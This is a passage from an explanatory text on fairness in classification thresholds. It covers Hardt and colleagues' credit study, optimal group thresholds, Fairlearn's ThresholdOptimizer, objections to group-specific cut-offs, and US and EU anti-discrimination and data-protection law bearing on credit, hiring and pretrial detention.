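To see what each criterion would cost, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers. They counted people as defaulters if they were at least 90 days late on a payment on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and 18% of people with that score defaulted. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a loan makes money if the chance of default is below 18%, so lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

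| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separate scores that approve the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores per group, with random approval between them | 80.2% |
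| Demographic parity | Separate scores that approve the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than non-defaulters in other groups. Equal opportunity removed that gap and reduced profit by 7.2%. Equalized odds reduced profit by 19.8%, because the scores predicted default less well for minority groups and the lender had to classify every group as inaccurately as the group with the least accurate predictions. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

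Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity rightly makes the lender bear the consequences of a weak score, since applicants can't improve the score themselves. A lender that only maximises profit can turn away most of a small group that its score predicts badly and lose little. If it has to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, a weak score forces it to approve more defaulters, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Hardt and colleagues recommend separate thresholds only once better features and more data are no longer an option.

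The profit figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they are based on default on any account, and someone who defaults on one account may still repay a particular loan. The default rate on new loans at a score of 620 was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader outcome because it showed the difference between the two criteria more clearly.

### The most accurate rule for a given gap

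Theory supports using separate thresholds. Menon and Williamson (*The cost of fairness in binary classification*, 2018) proved that, for measures of this kind, the most accurate fair classifier applies a threshold to each person's probability of being positive. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues derived an expression for the group thresholds that satisfy equal opportunity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, 2024) extended the result to any permitted gap between groups.

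Write $\eta$ for a person's probability of being positive, given their features and group. Write $\pi_A$ for the share of the whole population who are positive members of A, and $\pi_B$ for the share who are positive members of B. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate rule under a limit on the TPR gap is

$$\text{accept in } A \text{ if } \eta > \frac{\pi_A}{2\pi_A - t}, \qquad \text{accept in } B \text{ if } \eta > \frac{\pi_B}{2\pi_B + t}.$$

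When $t$ is zero, both cut-offs are one half. A positive $t$ raises A's cut-off and lowers B's, which shrinks a TPR gap that favours A. A negative $t$ does the opposite.

The formula comes from comparing two effects of accepting someone. Accepting is right with probability $\eta$ and wrong with probability $1-\eta$, so on average it adds $2\eta - 1$ to accuracy. Accepting a member of A also raises A's TPR, in proportion to $\eta/\pi_A$. The rule accepts the person if the gain in accuracy outweighs the increase in the TPR gap, that is, if $2\eta - 1 > t\,\eta/\pi_A$. Rearranging this gives A's cut-off.

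The parameter $t$ is therefore the number of percentage points of error the rule will accept to reduce the TPR gap by one more percentage point. In practice, the lender chooses the largest gap it will allow and searches for the $t$ closest to zero that meets the limit. The search is easy because the signed gap never rises as $t$ increases.

In the weaker-score example, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are both 0.25, and the rule gives these results.

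| $t$ | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap | FPR gap | Errors per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.150 | −0.150 | 234 |
| 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.819 | 0.742 | 0.078 | −0.224 | 235 |
| 0.085 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.304 | 240 |

(The cut-offs here are probabilities. In raw scores, the first row corresponds to thresholds of 1 for A and 0.5 for B.)

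Closing the first half of the gap adds one or two errors per 1,000 people, and closing the rest adds about five more. Zeng and colleagues prove that removing the last percentage points of a gap always adds the most errors. Allowing a small gap can therefore add far fewer errors than requiring exact equality. Meanwhile, the FPR gap doubles because the rule does not constrain it.

The same $t$ moves a smaller group's cut-off further. If B made up a tenth of the population instead of half, a $t$ of 0.04 would put B's cut-off at 0.36 and A's at 0.52. Each positive accepted from a small group raises that group's TPR by more, so closing the gap there takes fewer changed decisions.

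If false positives and false negatives are not equally bad, the same method starts from a cut-off other than one half. For equalized odds, the rule uses two weights, one for the TPR gap and one for the FPR gap.

### When the decision-maker cannot use group membership

Sometimes law or policy forbids a decision-maker to look at a person's group. Zeng and colleagues show that the most accurate fair rule then uses the group only in training. For a person with features $x$, it computes

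$$w(x) = \frac{\Pr\{\text{positive and in } A \mid x\}}{\pi_A} - \frac{\Pr\{\text{positive and in } B \mid x\}}{\pi_B}$$

and accepts the person if their probability of being positive is above $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{t}{2}\,w(x)$. The cut-off now varies from person to person. It is higher for people whose features resemble those of A's positives and lower for people who resemble B's.

Suppose that the groups are equally large, half of each is positive and the features predict the outcome in the same way in both. With a $t$ of 0.085, the cut-off is 0.58 for someone who has a 90% chance of belonging to A, based on their features, and 0.44 for someone who has a 90% chance of belonging to B. These cut-offs apply whatever the person's real group, so a member of B whose features are typical of A has to meet the higher cut-off. A decision-maker who knows the group could apply this rule too, so the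 rule can't be more accurate than the best rule that uses group membership and has the same gap.

A decision-maker who sees only the score has even fewer options, mainly the choice of a shared threshold. According to *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, using a shared threshold sacrifices both fairness and accuracy.

*CAFP* (2026) describes a different way to avoid asking for a person's group. It runs the model twice on each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two predictions. This removes the direct effect of the group label, but not differences that come through other features. If a score is weaker for group B because the other features describe B's members less well, averaging would not close the gap.

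### Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer implements the 2016 method. It tries every possible threshold for each group and picks the combination that best meets the user's objective while satisfying the fairness criterion. It needs each person's group membership at decision time.

In the documentation's example, a model predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. When the user asks for equal TPRs for men and women, the tool flags all women who score above 0.110 and flags those who score between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of 37%. For men, the two thresholds are 0.104 and 0.099, and the tool almost always uses 0.104. The random mixing is slight and only makes the rates match exactly.

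Equalized odds requires much more randomness. In the same example with race as the protected attribute, the scores predict readmission best for Asian patients, so the tool has to worsen its decisions about them. It ignores the scores of 44.5% of Asian patients and flags each of those patients with a probability of 51.1%. It therefore flags about 23% of the Asian patients with the lowest scores and fails to flag about 22% of those with the highest. It ignores the scores of 7% of White patients. Fairlearn cautions users to check carefully whether such a result is acceptable in their setting.

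Because ThresholdOptimizer draws a random number for each prediction, the same patient can get different answers on different days. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) fixed the random seed of every model, but identical runs still gave different results until Narla also fixed the seed that ThresholdOptimizer uses at prediction time.

### Cruz and Hardt's comparison with other methods

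Researchers have proposed hundreds of more elaborate methods, many of which change the training data or the training process, but theory suggests that they may add little. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score gives everyone's true probability of being positive, the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds needs only that score and the person's group. A slightly inaccurate score still gives a nearly optimal classifier. For example, if the share above any threshold is always within 0.01 of the ideal score's, among both the positives and the negatives of each group, the repaired classifier's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within about 0.03 of the best possible.

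Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether this holds in practice. They compared 20 methods: four ordinary types of model and 16 combinations of these models with five fairness methods. They trained 50 versions of each method, with different settings, on each prediction task. In total, they trained 11,000 models in 11 experiments on six datasets drawn from the US census and a survey of medical spending.

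Two problems distorted earlier comparisons between separate thresholds and other fairness methods. Researchers usually required separate thresholds to satisfy the fairness criterion exactly but allowed other methods a small gap between groups, which helped those methods' accuracy. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better at fairness because its model produced better scores.

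To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best separate thresholds for any permitted gap. They solved the second with a step they call unprocessing, which sets the group thresholds of a model trained for fairness for accuracy alone, to show how good its underlying scores are. For each task, they then picked the model with the most accurate scores, set separate group thresholds for it at each permitted gap, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on new data.

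On every task, the most accurate model, when given separate thresholds for each group, matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every level of equalized odds gap, within the margin of error. The best scores came from an ordinary model on two of the five census tasks and from a model trained with a fairness method on the other three. On those three tasks, the fairness method improved the scores, and the separate thresholds then reduced the equalized odds gap. One of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

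In the weaker-score example, the number of errors depends heavily on the permitted gap. The most accurate rule with no fairness limit makes 234 errors per 1,000 people. Exact equal opportunity adds only six, while exact equalized odds adds 75, for a total of 309. Allowing an equalized odds gap of 0.05 cuts the errors to 284, and each further percentage point removes about five more until the gap reaches 0.15, where the limit no longer has any effect. The lender still has to randomise at any gap below 0.15 because A's ROC curve is so far above B's. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, the groups' curves are closer together, and a permitted gap of 0.05 removes the need to randomise.

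Cruz and Hardt tested only tables of data, such as census records, and not images or text. Existing models probably come close to the true probabilities for such tables. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in 2017 where separate thresholds are not the best method. Their own method also uses each person's group at decision time, so the results don't show which method is best when a decision-maker can't use that information.

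### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly refined separate thresholds instead of replacing them. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* chooses each group's TPR and FPR directly from the region between its ROC curve and the diagonal, so it can meet several fairness limits at once. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on synthetic data generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original records. Methods that adjust a finished model stayed reliable on these data, even when the adjustments used only privacy-protected data. Methods that change the data or the training were more fragile.

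Two other papers argue that the model's training still matters. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, train a model so that applying separate thresholds later reduces accuracy less. They work out how much accuracy a classifier regains when its fairness limit loosens. The gain comes from the people whose decisions change, so their training method moves more people close to the boundary of the fairest rule. This method consistently did better than ordinary separate thresholds and about as well as methods that retrain the model for each limit. However, they define fairness as demographic parity, so their results don't contradict Cruz and Hardt's findings on equalized odds.

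Chai and colleagues retrain only the last layer of a neural network and add an adjustment for each group. They prove that this does better than standard repairs of a finished model. The proof concerns repairs to the outputs of a particular network, whereas Cruz and Hardt's best models all used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer on eight problems, including lending, criminal justice, health care and education, with two or three types of model for each. With the equalized odds setting, the gap shrank in 12 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but in only 3 of the 7 where it started below 0.1. In the best result, the gap in a model predicting whether law students would pass the bar exam fell from 0.528 to 0.007. In the worst, the gap between types of business in a model of agricultural loans grew from 0.073 to 0.177. Five of the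 14 cases with large gaps use the same law school data, and some of the failures came from very small groups or from thresholds fitted to data the model had memorised.

The tool's results also depend on the objective the user chooses. Narla told it to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, which gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. In one test, a model of loans from the online lender Lending Club predicted default 2.8 times as often for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest incomes as for the quarter with the highest. Thresholds set for demographic parity brought the ratio to 0.97. But the share of borrowers flagged rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla did not test the same objective without a fairness limit, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the limit rather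 than the objective.

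## Objections to separate thresholds, and the law

Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that separate thresholds are often the most accurate way to close an error gap. But using them requires a decision-maker to treat people differently because of their group, which many people think is wrong and the law often forbids.

### Equal risks, unequal decisions

In the weaker-score example, the most accurate rule that equalizes the TPRs has a cut-off of 60% for group A and 43% for group B. An applicant from A with a 55% chance of repaying has reason to complain, because the rule rejects them but accepts an applicant from B with a 45% chance.

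Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, turn this complaint into a theorem. They consider a court that decides whom to detain before trial. Let $Y$ be 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime when released, and let $d$ be 1 if the court detains them. Let $p$ be the defendant's risk given everything the court can observe, and let $c$ be the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. The value of a rule is

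$$E[Yd - cd] = E[d\,(p-c)].$$

Detaining someone with risk $p$ adds a net benefit of $p-c$, which is positive only when $p$ is above $c$. The best rule therefore detains everyone whose risk is above $c$, whatever their group. If the court must also equalize detention rates or FPRs, the best rule has a threshold for each group, and the thresholds are equal only by coincidence.

When FPRs must be equal, the proof works by swapping people within a group. Suppose a court releases 100 detainees with a 10% risk, 90 of whom are harmless. It can then detain 150 people with a 40% risk, 90 of whom are also harmless. The FPR stays the same, but the court prevents 50 more crimes on average. The court can repeat such swaps until it detains only the riskiest people in the group.

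Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much fairness limits reduce public safety, using ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They used a model without race to predict violent rearrest within two years, and every decision rule they compared detained 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Share of detainees whom the uniform threshold would release | Increase in violent crime |
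|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPRs | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The last column compares crime by released defendants with its level under a uniform threshold. If a court applied the equal-FPR rule to all 3,377 defendants, it would detain about 1,013 people. About 142 of them would have gone free under the uniform threshold, and the equal-FPR rule would release the same number of riskier people instead.

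The theorem is about true risk, and people with equal scores may not have equal risk. COMPAS scores overstate women's risk compared with men's, so detaining men who score 6 or higher and women who score 8 or higher would treat people of equal risk more equally than detaining everyone who scores 6 or higher. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also point out that a feature such as stable housing may predict crime less well for minority defendants. Adding race to the model would correct for this but raises legal problems, and dropping the feature can produce crude scores like those seen in redlining.

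A uniform threshold can hide deliberate discrimination. A redlining bank discriminates by ignoring information about the group it disfavours, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a court that ignores information about the group it favours. In their example, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of White defendants reoffend. The court sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every White defendant a risk of 20%. A threshold of 30% then detains only Black defendants, although both groups' scores are calibrated.

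The uniform threshold also leaves large racial gaps in detention. In Broward County it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White ones, and among people not rearrested for violence, 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White ones. Such gaps can arise even when scores are accurate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest reducing the harm while keeping one threshold, by collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community supervision.

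Much of the disagreement is about $c$. The theorem assumes that every detention does the same harm, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that jailing a sole carer does more. If Long is right that each wrongful detention does more damage in a community that already has many, the best threshold for that community is higher even without a fairness constraint. The calculation also leaves out long-term effects, such as the wealth that loans can build in a community that lenders have neglected.

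### Levelling down

Another objection is that a fairness rule may reach equality by making one group worse off without helping the other. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, work out when this happens. They compare the most accurate decision rule under a fairness constraint with the most accurate one without it. They assume that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities, so their results don't depend on a training method or a sample size. The results cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal FPRs, each separately.

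If the decision-maker can use group membership, the rate the limit targets never falls for the disadvantaged group and never rises for the advantaged group. A tighter limit strengthens both effects. In the weaker-score example, equal opportunity raises group B's TPR and lowers group A's.

The rule still has a drawback for the disadvantaged group, because the additional people it accepts are less likely to repay than those already accepted. Of 500 people in B, it accepts about 24 more who would repay and 27 more who would default. B's precision falls from 0.69 to 0.65, while A's rises from 0.84 to 0.87. Yang and colleagues warn that defaults damage borrowers' credit records and can make the whole group look riskier.

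This guarantee does not extend to equalized odds, which constrains both TPR and FPR. In the weaker-score example, the best equalized odds rule leaves B's TPR and FPR unchanged from the unconstrained rule, and all the extra errors come from the coin flips for members of A. The objection is right in this case, and the best reply is Hardt and colleagues' argument that the extra errors push the lender to collect better data about B.

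A rule that doesn't use group membership can make both groups worse off. It adjusts the cut-off according to people's features instead, and some members of each group have features typical of the other. Yang and colleagues call these people "masked" candidates.

An invented example shows how this works. Groups A and B each have 100 positives, and the lender sees three types of application.

| Application | A's positives | B's positives | Decision with no fairness limit |
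|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 60 | Accept |
| Middling | 30 | 10 | Accept |
| Weak | 10 | 30 | Refuse |

The TPRs are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The lender can equalize them by refusing the middling applications, which lowers both TPRs to 0.6, or by accepting the weak ones, which raises both to 1. Which option adds fewer errors depends on how many applicants would default. If 38 people with middling applications and 360 with weak ones would default, refusing the middling ones adds 2 errors and accepting the weak ones adds 320. The most accurate rule with equal TPRs then takes loans away from ten creditworthy members of B. If the numbers of defaulters are 5 and 42, refusing the middling applications adds 35 errors and accepting the weak ones adds 2, so the most accurate rule with equal TPRs gives loans to more creditworthy members of both groups.

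Yang and colleagues put a price on changing the decision for people with features $x$:

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{\eta(x)-c}{\nu(x)},$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the probability of being positive, $c$ is the usual cut-off, and $\nu(x)$ is positive for features more typical of A's positives and negative for features more typical of B's. Neither group's rate rises if every price on A's side is at or below every price on B's side. Neither falls if every price on A's side is above every price on B's side. In other populations the result can go either way.

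If the first lender in the example could use group membership, it could refuse about two thirds of A's middling applications and none of B's, which would equalize the TPRs at 0.7. A law meant to protect people by forbidding separate thresholds can therefore leave a disadvantaged group worse off than separate thresholds would.

### Decisions by lottery

Satisfying equalized odds usually requires some randomness, as in the coin flips for group A. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examine how this affects applicants, using the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues studied, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

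Their equalized odds rule gives White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 the same 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A White applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Black applicants between their two thresholds have a 97.2% chance, and neither the 50% nor the 97.2% chance is available to the other group. Small and colleagues consider this difference unfair in itself. They call the alternative "equalised individual odds", meaning that any odds available to one group are available to the other.

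A single ordinary threshold also creates a jump, and a larger one, since it raises an applicant's probability of acceptance from 0 to 100% rather than from 0 to 50%. With a lottery, however, chance decides the outcome for applicants between the thresholds, and a better score within that range makes no difference.

Small and colleagues fix the first of these problems by letting the probability of acceptance rise with the score. Suppose the fixed rule accepts people who score between its lower threshold $t_0$ and upper threshold $t_1$ with probability $q$. The simplest replacement rises in a straight line from 0 at $t_0$ to $q$ at $t_0 + (1-q)(t_1-t_0)$, then in another straight line to 1 at $t_1$. The average probability over the interval is still $q$. Because people's scores are not spread evenly over the interval, the thresholds and $q$ need refitting to equalize the error rates. Small and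 colleagues also tried three curved versions.

Accuracy hardly changed. For White borrowers, it was 82.42% with a fixed chance of approval and between 82.43% and 82.44% with the four smoother versions, and the remaining equalized odds gaps were below 0.0002. The smoother versions made a White applicant with a score of 49.5 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25. With the quadratic curve, however, one extra point can still raise a Black applicant's chance by as much as 42 percentage points. The fourth-order curve is less steep, but unless $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, a higher score can sometimes lower the chance of approval.

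Even with smoothing, randomized thresholds can give two people with the same score different answers. A lender that makes one random draw per person looks arbitrary, and one that draws again for each application encourages people to keep applying. Someone with a 50% chance of approval who applies three times has an 87.5% chance of being approved at least once. Allowing a small gap between groups' error rates can sometimes remove the need for randomization, which is better where people will not accept a decision made by chance.

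### Decisions that flip back and forth

Without the lottery, an applicant's decision can switch back and forth as the fairness limit gets stricter. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, show that common methods lack slack-consistency, the property that a stricter limit moves each applicant's decision in one direction at most, from no to yes or from yes to no.

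One of their examples uses equal opportunity and perfectly accurate scores. Each group has four score levels, with chances of being positive of 95%, 52.5%, 20% and 15% in group 1, and 45%, 35%, 20% and 10% in group 2. If the groups are the same size, a quarter of each group is at each level, and no decisions are random, the most accurate rule under each limit is as follows.

| Largest TPR gap allowed | Levels accepted in group 1 | Levels accepted in group 2 | Errors per 1,000 people | Decision for a person in group 1 with a 52.5% chance |
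|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Top two | None | 247 | Yes |
| 0.6 | Top one | None | 253 | No |
| 0.4 | Top two | Top one | 259 | Yes |
| 0.2 | Top one | Top one | 266 | No |
| 0.1 | Top two | Top two | 297 | Yes |
| 0 | None | None | 366 | No |

The decision about the person changes five times as the limit tightens, although nothing about the person changes. The few score levels allow only a few combinations of true positive rates, so the best permitted combination changes abruptly.

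Nachum and Jiang also found reversals on real data. They fitted ordinary models to Adult, COMPAS and a dataset on crime in American communities, then searched for the best group thresholds at each fairness limit. In most cases the thresholds moved back and forth as the limit changed. Models trained with a fairness limit also showed reversals, sometimes even in a group's average prediction. Yang and colleagues note that when a classifier doesn't use group membership, a loose limit can push a group's rate below its starting point and a tighter one can push it above.

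The reversals stop, at least for demographic parity and equal opportunity, if the scores are the true probabilities given both the features and the group, and the lender can randomise. In the example, the lender would first phase out the 52.5% level in group 1, then accept the top level in group 2, and finally accept a random 35% of group 2's next level. The TPRs would be equal with 279 errors per 1,000 people instead of 366, and the decision for the person with a 52.5% chance would change only once, from yes to no. Nachum and Jiang admit that many organisations can't meet these conditions, because they don't know people's groups or can't defend a lottery. An organisation can at least check how decisions change at slightly looser and tighter limits before it chooses a limit.

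### Two legal uses of group data

An organisation can use group data in two ways, which the law treats very differently. It can compare how several shared thresholds would affect each group, then choose one and apply it to everyone. Or it can look up each person's group and apply that group's threshold. In American law, applying a different threshold because of race or sex is disparate treatment, a form of intentional discrimination. A neutral rule, such as a shared threshold, can cause disparate impact if it harms one group without sufficient justification.

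In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 makes it unlawful to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or to adjust the scores on those grounds. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which state employment offices reported an applicant's rank within their own racial group. The ban applies even if the adjustment would make predictions more accurate.

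Courts have allowed different thresholds in limited cases where the same score means different things for different groups. *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016) concerned an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees. A federal appeals court held that fitness standards may differ by sex if they reflect physical differences and require the same level of fitness from both sexes. It is unclear whether courts would extend this reasoning to a computer-generated hiring score, and different thresholds by race would be much harder to defend.

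Choosing a shared cut-off after considering its effect on each group is legally safer than setting separate cut-offs, especially if the choice is made before anyone takes the test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of firefighters' promotion exams after seeing that too few minority candidates had passed. The ruling still allowed employers to consider, when designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

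For decades American agencies used the four-fifths rule as a warning sign, flagging a selection procedure if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of another's. In the shift example with equal base rates of one half, a shared threshold of 0.75 selects 56% of A and 44% of B, a ratio of 0.78, which fails. At 0.25 the ratio is 0.82, which passes, but the equalized odds gap grows from 0.121 to 0.175. An employer that wants a small equalized odds gap may therefore choose a different threshold from one that wants to pass the four-fifths rule.

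Courts and other government bodies also face a constitutional barrier to separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that detaining a White defendant while releasing an equally risky Black one would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American judges apply to government rules. A uniform threshold avoids that test unless someone shows that officials chose it to discriminate.

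### Fair lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Its main regulation, Regulation B, bars lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit decision. An American lender therefore could not legally use the separate thresholds by race in Hardt and colleagues' credit study.

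Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgage monitoring and a lender's own compliance tests. Many lenders therefore can't measure an error gap directly and have to estimate race from names and addresses. The regulation is more lenient about age, which a statistically sound scoring system may use as long as being 62 or older doesn't count against an applicant.

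The nearest legal equivalent to a lower threshold has been the special purpose credit programme, which lets a lender offer credit to a disadvantaged class. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act, published a guide to these programmes in 2020. In November 2025 it proposed to stop for-profit lenders from using race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for them. It also proposed to remove disparate impact from Regulation B. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the Bureau withdrew the guide in June 2026, after rolling back its fair-lending rules.

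### Federal agencies abandon disparate impact

In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to begin removing it from their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers and home-loan borrowers can still sue for disparate impact. Congress wrote it into employment law in the same 1991 Act that banned separate cut-offs, and in 2015 the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

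The order has had more effect on programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in these programmes, but since 2001 private citizens have been unable to sue under it over disparate impact. Only agencies could enforce that standard, and several have now dropped it. The Justice Department changed its rules in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its own. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July and will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)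 describes a similar final rule from the health department.

Some agencies go further and argue that disparate impact rules themselves cause discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases in August 2026 because, it said, they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Justice Department made a similar argument in a June opinion on employment guidelines. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that its practice was rational, and a worker would have to identify an equally effective, less harmful alternative.

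Under that last requirement, a worker might propose a slightly lower shared cut-off as the alternative, but an employer could answer that the higher one picks better workers, and any loss of accuracy might defeat the claim. The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, which may read the statute differently.

The guidelines date from 1978 and contain the four-fifths rule. In October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the commission approved the final rule in December. Employers lose a familiar benchmark, but the 1991 Act still allows disparate-impact claims and bans separate cut-offs.

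### Sensitive data in the European Union

European law makes a similar distinction between direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination, which happens through a neutral rule. Separate thresholds by ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination. EU law permits some positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but courts read this exception narrowly. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better qualified ones.

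Data protection law adds another obstacle, because an auditor needs to know each person's group. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not on the list, so a gap between men and women is easier to measure than one between ethnic groups. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. Such decisions may use Article 9 data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards.

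Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record their reasons, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and delaying the Act's high-risk rules, so anyone relying on the permission should check the version in force.

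Article 10(5) suits an auditor who compares the groups' error rates at several shared thresholds and then deletes the data, but it is a poor fit for group-specific thresholds, which require knowing each person's group for every new decision. A provider could instead use the data to train a model that ignores group membership when it makes decisions. The provider should then check each group's TPR before and after the correction, because such a model can make both groups worse off.

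## Choosing a threshold when fairness is a goal

Where the law rules out separate thresholds for different groups, an organisation must still choose one threshold for everybody. In the four-score example, the equalized odds gap ranges from 0 to 0.9 depending on that choice. It is safest to decide first which errors do harm, then find the threshold with the least total harm, and only then check how much a different threshold would improve fairness, because the threshold with the smallest gap can be useless.

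### Whom the errors harm

When a clinic uses a score to decide who gets a follow-up test, a false negative leaves a sick person untreated, and a false positive sends a healthy person for an unnecessary test. The clinic should care most about the TPR gap if the test is a blood sample, but the FPR gap matters much more if it is a risky biopsy. The clinic should choose which gap to prioritize before it sees any results, because otherwise it can report whichever gap looks smaller.

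Whoever sets the threshold also has to choose which groups to compare. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) points out that people under 30 may fare as well as people over 60 while those aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than those aged 60 to 65, so whether an audit finds a gap can depend on the age bands. Checking sex and ethnicity separately can also hide a gap between, say, Black women and White men. But combining two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands makes 40 groups, and equalized odds needs a TPR and an FPR for each, often from very few people.

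### The threshold with the lowest cost

Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, and suppose that a person's chance of being positive is $p$. A yes costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, and a no costs $p\,c_{FN}$. The yes is at least as cheap when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} \le p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

$$p \;\ge\; t^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

With calibrated scores, $t^*$ is the threshold with the lowest expected cost, and it depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false positive. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs four times as much as a false positive, it is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$.

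The formula also works in reverse. Using a threshold $t$ on calibrated scores implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false positive. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied models that predict complications after surgery in American veterans' hospitals. They chose the thresholds that maximised the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, which were 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. These thresholds imply that a missed death is about 25 times as bad as a false positive, a missed readmission 10 times and a missed pneumonia 26 times. Few doctors would consider a missed pneumonia as bad as a missed death. The method gives this result because it weights errors by how rare the outcome is, regardless of how severe it is.

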